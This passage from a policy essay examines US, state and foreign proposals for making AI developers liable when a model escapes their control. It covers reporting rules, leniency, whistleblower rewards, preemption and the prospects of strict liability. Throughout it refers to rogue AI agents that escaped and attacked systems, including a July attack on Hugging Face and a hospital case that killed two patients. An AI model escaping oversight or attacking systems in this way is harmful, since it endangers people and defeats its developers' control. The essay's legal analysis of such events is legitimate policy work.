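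| Bill | What it would add | Would it cover the July attack? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown orders, reports within 15 days, preserved weights and telemetry | Probably not | Introduced on 23 July; in the House Homeland Security Committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Reports within 72 hours, audits, suspension orders | Very probably | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; revision outlined on 19 November, no new text |
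| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for identifying, monitoring and logging agents | It would require no report | Introduced in September; no later action known |

### Getting developers to own up

Even with these bills, the authorities would often learn of an escape only from the developer, and the severe rule would give the developer a reason to hide it. Competition law uses leniency to solve a similar problem. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to report it to the US Justice Department can avoid prosecution, but must still compensate its customers. An AI law could similarly spare a developer from insolvency and prosecution if it reported an escape within 72 hours. In the hospital case, reporting would then cost the owners $500 million instead of $40 billion, and hiding the escape would save them money on average only if the chance of discovery were below 1.25%.

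Leniency works well against cartels because several companies know the secret and each worries that another will confess first. Often only one developer knows about an escape, so it doesn't have that worry. Leniency would also change the purpose of the severe rule. A company that always reported promptly would never face insolvency, so the harshest penalties would punish hiding an escape rather than losing control. That rule is much easier to defend because hiding an escape is deliberate.

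American law on oil spills already punishes concealment more severely than carelessness. Someone in charge of a facility who knows about a spill and doesn't report it immediately can go to prison for up to five years, while negligently causing one carries at most a year for a first offence. Prosecutors can't use the report against the individual who made it, unless it was false. An AI law could copy both provisions. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can already lead to 20 years in prison under a law Congress passed after Enron, but that law doesn't stop a company from deleting its logs on a weekly schedule.

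Aviation separates learning what went wrong from assigning blame. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't punish anyone, and victims who sue for damages can't use its report on the cause as evidence. They have to prove their case from the underlying facts. NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for smaller problems. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the scheme doesn't offer protection for crimes or accidents.

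This would suit AI near misses, including the many escapes that harm nobody. But it would work poorly with an automatic trigger, because engineers would be less frank with investigators whose findings could bankrupt their employer. The legislature would need separate bodies to find the cause and to decide whether the trigger has been met.

Employees may know about an escape before any regulator does. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, so they didn't help the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who complained in 2024 about risks that weren't illegal. The severe rule would make an escape unlawful, so those laws could protect someone who reported one, but they might not protect an engineer who warned that the next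 test was unsafe.

The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations of the Act itself. A separate bill from October would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies that the Federal Trade Commission oversees, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky, 2026).

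Protecting whistleblowers may not be enough when employees own shares. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Under automatic insolvency, an engineer with the same stake would lose all of it by reporting an escape. Rewards could make up for that loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. If the government confiscated $39.5 billion from the developer in the hospital case, even 10% would be almost $4 billion, so a cap of perhaps $20 million would make more sense. The reward should come from the confiscated surplus, not the victims' share.

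Fine-insured bounties would offer much larger rewards. The website Extinction Bounties proposes huge fines for developing unsafe AI, set to match the harm the AI might do, with the whole fine going to whoever exposes the violation first. Developers would carry insurance against the fines, and their insurers would audit them closely. Secret projects would be hard to run because any colleague might be collecting evidence.

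That might well expose deliberate violations, but it has serious problems as a way to handle accidents. An employee could earn more by letting a small escape grow than by stopping it, or could even cause one. Engineers who expect to be reported might stop discussing their mistakes, which would make accidents more likely. If the informer takes the whole fine, none of it is left for the hospital. The site also suggests leaving the definition of a violation "a little fuzzy", which is unacceptable for an offence that could bankrupt someone. If fines matched the harm from a catastrophe, no insurer could cover them.

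For accidents, leniency combined with a severe penalty for concealment looks best, with moderate rewards for employees if the company stays silent.

### Defendants out of reach

The developer might be in a country whose only connection to the hospital is the internet. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials investigate abroad, but only "consistent with applicable law", so they would usually need the other government's help. They could get some records from American cloud companies, which must obey valid orders for data they store overseas. The EU's AI Act also allows confidentiality agreements with other countries, which Arnold and Llerena see as a way for Europe to share what it learns about incidents.

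Extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. No country today makes losing control of an AI system a strict-liability crime, so a country that passed such a law would struggle to extradite an executive from one that hadn't. Some countries also refuse to hand over their own citizens, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and none is known to have stood trial. India never secured the extradition of Union Carbide's head after the Bhopal disaster, even though it had a treaty with the United States.

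A court can seize whatever the foreign developer owns locally, such as money in a bank or payments due from customers. If those assets came to $300 million, $200 million of the damages in the hospital case would remain unpaid. The victims could ask a court in the developer's home country to enforce the rest, and many countries enforce foreign awards of compensation. But courts generally refuse to collect another government's fines. The American government would therefore collect almost nothing abroad on a $44 billion penalty, though the victims in the hospital case might still collect the rest of their ordinary damages.

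A country's most useful tool for enforcing the rule against foreign developers is probably control over access to its market. The EU already requires most foreign companies that sell general-purpose models there to appoint a local representative, and its officials can order a dangerous model off the market. A country could also require foreign developers to deposit money, carry insurance and keep copies of their logs locally. These conditions only work on companies that want customers in the country, so they would not help against a laboratory that sells nothing there but whose model escapes onto the internet.

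A company might also move its staff and assets abroad to avoid the rule. If it moved assets after an accident to keep them from its victims, a bankruptcy court could reverse the transfers, usually going back at least two years, but only if it could enforce its order against whoever now held the assets. The FRONTIER Act would help trace owners, because privately held developers would have to name anyone who had owned 5% or more of the company in the past five years, though the penalty for not filing is only $10,000 a day. A deposit that the government kept for several years after a company left would be harder to avoid.

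Anonymous users of open weights are even harder to reach. Police may find them through payments, stolen data or a mistake they make, as happens with other hackers. If the police don't find them, victims can sue only whoever released the weights. The best open models come from China, where an American judgment may be difficult to enforce. Cloud companies could check who rents large amounts of computing power, but that wouldn't catch someone who owns enough machines.

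Foreign governments are mostly immune from lawsuits. In *Doe v Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed a case brought by an American whose computer in Maryland had allegedly been infected with Ethiopian government spyware. The court did so because the exception to immunity required the entire wrong to happen in the United States, and part of it had happened abroad. A foreign government that ran an AI agent from its own territory would probably be immune for the same reason. The remaining responses are political, such as sanctions.

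The US federal government is protected from strict liability claims unless Congress allows them. In *Laird v Nelms* (1972), property owners in North Carolina sued over damage from the sonic booms of military aircraft, and the Supreme Court held that Congress had not allowed such claims. If the model had escaped from a military laboratory instead of a company, the families would have to prove negligence or another wrongful act, unless the new law expressly let them rely on strict liability.

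## Could such a law be passed?

Congress or a state legislature would have to pass most of the severe rule. By late 2026, politicians in both American parties were saying that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, but they disagreed about whether a careful company should pay too.

### The Senate hearing on rogue AI

On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Hawley's bill with the Democrat Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, requires fault. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes his summary of the case for liability as "if you break it, you pay for it", which taken literally is strict liability. But Roll Call also quotes him blaming companies that make a product "in a reckless kind of way".

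Paul Ohm called for strict liability that went further than Hawley's bill and covered damage to critical infrastructure as well as injuries and deaths. He thought negligence, product liability and consumer law might already cover some attacks, but expected "a lot of confusing case law" without a new statute. Under his proposal, the developer in the hospital case would have to compensate the two patients' families. Hugging Face would probably receive nothing, because nobody was hurt.

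Most of the other witnesses wanted rules that apply before an accident, such as Marius Hobbhahn's plan for independent researchers inside the companies. According to LaCasse, Daniel Kokotajlo asked Congress to make developers disclose their incident logs and how much computing they use to control their models.

Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee mostly stressed the need to compete with China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst of Iowa. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared this concern. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents run loose.

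Competition with China is a weaker argument against ordinary strict liability than against a pause, because a developer that pays $500 million out of $40 billion can keep competing with Chinese laboratories. Under automatic insolvency, one accident could remove a leading American developer from the competition, so senators who worry about China would have a much better reason to vote against it.

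It isn't clear whether Senators Hawley and Murphy have introduced their bill. Graham reported on 1 October that they had, but a day later LaCasse described only plans to introduce it.

### What the White House means by liability

Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the government will not give AI companies a "liability shield". Bessent called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they wanted.

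Bessent's position would leave Hugging Face with the same uncertain claims it had in July. President Trump has written that the government already has "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

On 29 September, the day before the hearing, AI executives signed a White House commitment to safety controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding", which means a victim couldn't enforce it in court. Stanciuc reports that ten days later the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that delay would "not be tolerated". That warning doesn't give anyone a right to sue either.

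Hawley's complaint about the companies differs slightly from Bessent's. Hawley accuses them of wanting an antitrust exemption, which could let rival laboratories agree to slow down together, whereas a liability shield would stop victims from suing. Congress could grant either without the other.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus wants companies to be liable but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation (Marcus 2026, *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*). The incidents of 2026 support his view, because victims who never learn whose model attacked them can't sue. Liability therefore depends on reporting rules that only a legislature or regulator can impose.

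### Illinois considers a shield

No state appears to have introduced the ARCH Act. Gabriel Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on other bills that would increase developers' liability, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). In Illinois, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill that would have reduced developers' liability.

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". These are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts with "no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a crime if a human did it. This description of a model's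 behavior is close to a definition of loss of control. The bill would therefore have shielded developers in many of the disasters for which the ARCH Act would make them strictly liable.

To qualify for protection from liability, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on the model's risks at release. A developer that met these conditions would owe nothing even if its carelessness caused the harm. Since the developer writes its own protocol, it could promise very little and still be protected.

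Oddly, under this threshold a negligent developer could owe the full amount if its model did $900 million of damage, but nothing if it did $1.1 billion. The developer in the hospital case would get no protection, because the harm falls below both limits. An unreleased model might not qualify, because it would have no release report, although the bill made an exception for models similar to ones the developer had already evaluated.

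OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB 3444. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Another employee, Caitlin Niedermeyer, testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework. The bill's rules would have lapsed if Congress passed overlapping ones.

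Differing state laws are a problem for developers when they require different tests or reports. They are a weaker reason to shield developers from liability, because companies in other industries already face different liability law in each state. Anat Lior told Munis that the Illinois bill set the bar "very low", because it would be very hard to prove that a developer had acted intentionally. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed another Illinois bill, which would make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

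The Senate extended SB 3444's deadline several times and sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). In July Governor JB Pritzker signed a different law, SB 315. It follows the California and New York laws but also requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

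California had already made a similar choice. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which critics attacked for creating new liability, and a year later the state adopted the narrower SB 53 (Carnegie Endowment (2025)). The large states have so far agreed on reports and audits much more easily than on who should pay for the damage after a catastrophe.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and nothing else could prevent the harm. The bill would also bar states from enforcing tougher safety laws, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests*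 (2026).

Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the bill would be worse than no law.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing policy proposals into legislative language and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said the risk thresholds came from California law, but accepted that it might be time to reconsider them. The company conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to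 revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Cimino said the bill would not absolve companies of liability. If so, Anthropic's position is consistent with its opposition to SB 3444. But a federal law can preserve existing negligence claims and still stop states from adopting strict liability statutes, so the wording of the revised clause on state laws will matter more than Cimino's assurance.

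### How a federal law could cancel state liability

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", state laws that conflict with it. Congress can include a clause in a law that lists what states may not do. Even without such a clause, a court can refuse to apply a state law if a company couldn't obey both laws, or if the state law would obstruct the purpose of the federal one.

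A federal preemption clause can block state liability claims without mentioning liability. *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008) concerned a catheter that burst during a heart procedure. Federal regulators had approved the device, and a federal statute barred states from adding their own safety "requirements". The Supreme Court held that these included the duties imposed by state negligence and strict liability law, so the patient's claims under both failed. If Congress barred states from imposing "requirements" on frontier developers, a court could reject claims under a state's ARCH Act for the same reason.

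The result was different in *Silkwood v Kerr-McGee* (1984), a case about a worker contaminated with plutonium. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but the Court held that this did not rule out $10 million in punitive damages under state law. When Congress wrote the nuclear insurance scheme, it assumed that victims could still sue in state courts.

Supporters of strict liability need any federal AI law to expressly preserve state liability, including liability without fault and liability under future statutes. General wording might not be enough. In *Geier v American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a federal rule on airbags barred a lawsuit, even though the statute provided that complying with federal standards didn't remove liability.

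Some Republicans would restrict the states more broadly. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws to a budget bill. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says the attempt narrowly failed, although the Senate finally voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz has since revived the idea. Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but a warning can't invalidate a state law, and *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that several states have gone ahead.

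### Europe and China

The European Union has moved away from strict liability for AI. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk systems. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, instead kept fault as the basis of liability. It would have helped claimants get evidence, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did.

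The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw even this proposal, and did so that October. Its official reason was that it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the member states. It was also trying to simplify European rules, and industry groups had argued that the new Product Liability Directive made a second law unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of parliament responsible for the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. A strict liability proposal would probably face more opposition than this one, which still required fault.

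Italy approved a law in 2025 with criminal penalties for people who use AI to harm others, such as by spreading deepfakes. The penalties are not aimed at developers that lose control of a model.

China's government does not appear to have taken a public position on strict liability for frontier developers. The nearest evidence is a Hangzhou Internet Court case about a chatbot that gave a user false information. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product and required proof of fault. The ruling is weak evidence of how China would respond if an escaped model killed people.

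### Public opinion

Few polls cover liability. In a 2023 survey for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, nearly three-quarters of American voters said AI companies should be liable for harm from their technology. The Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Wired in April 2026 that 90% of the people it had polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability.

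Both groups want stricter rules, but neither result shows support for strict liability. Someone who thinks companies should pay only if they were careless could give the same answers as someone who thinks they should pay even if they were careful. There is no known poll on whether executives should go to prison for an accident, or whether their company should be shut down for it.

Polls about fear of AI are more common but are weaker evidence of support for such a law. A voter who fears AI might prefer a ban or a licensing system to lawsuits, and might oppose closing a company whose products they use at work.

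### Which parts have a sponsor and a text?

| Part of the proposal | Nearest text | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Strict civil liability | CLAIM Act discussion draft; ARCH Act model bill | Representative Lori Trahan for the CLAIM Act; none known for the ARCH Act |
| Forced insolvency | None; the "corporate death penalty" in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the closest | None for insolvency; Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar for the corporate death penalty |
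| Personal criminal liability | None without fault; the AI Agent Accountability Act would require fault | None without fault; Hawley and Murphy for the fault-based bill |
| Automatic trigger | The ARCH Act's harm threshold, for compensation only | None known |

Strict civil liability has the best chance, at least for deaths and serious injuries. It has a congressional sponsor, a draft and public support from legal scholars. But even the more cautious AI LEAD Act has been before the Senate since September 2025. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* said at the time that the bill was unlikely to pass as written.

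A crime based on recklessness or negligence is also plausible, because Hawley and Murphy come from different parties and the idea fits existing criminal law. Removing the fault requirement would probably lose some votes.

No one has drafted or sponsored a bill that would force developers into insolvency. A separate bill from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to test advanced systems and recommend ways to manage superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". A government that took over a developer would probably want to keep it running rather than bankrupt it.

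An automatic trigger could probably pass only if its consequences were as mild as California's duty to report. No legislature has agreed on an event that should force a company to close.

A serious accident could quickly change the prospects for such a law. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for roughly fifteen years before the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and then passed the Oil Pollution Act within seventeen months. Legislators in a hurry tend to use existing drafts, which for AI would mean strict civil liability or a crime that requires proof of fault.
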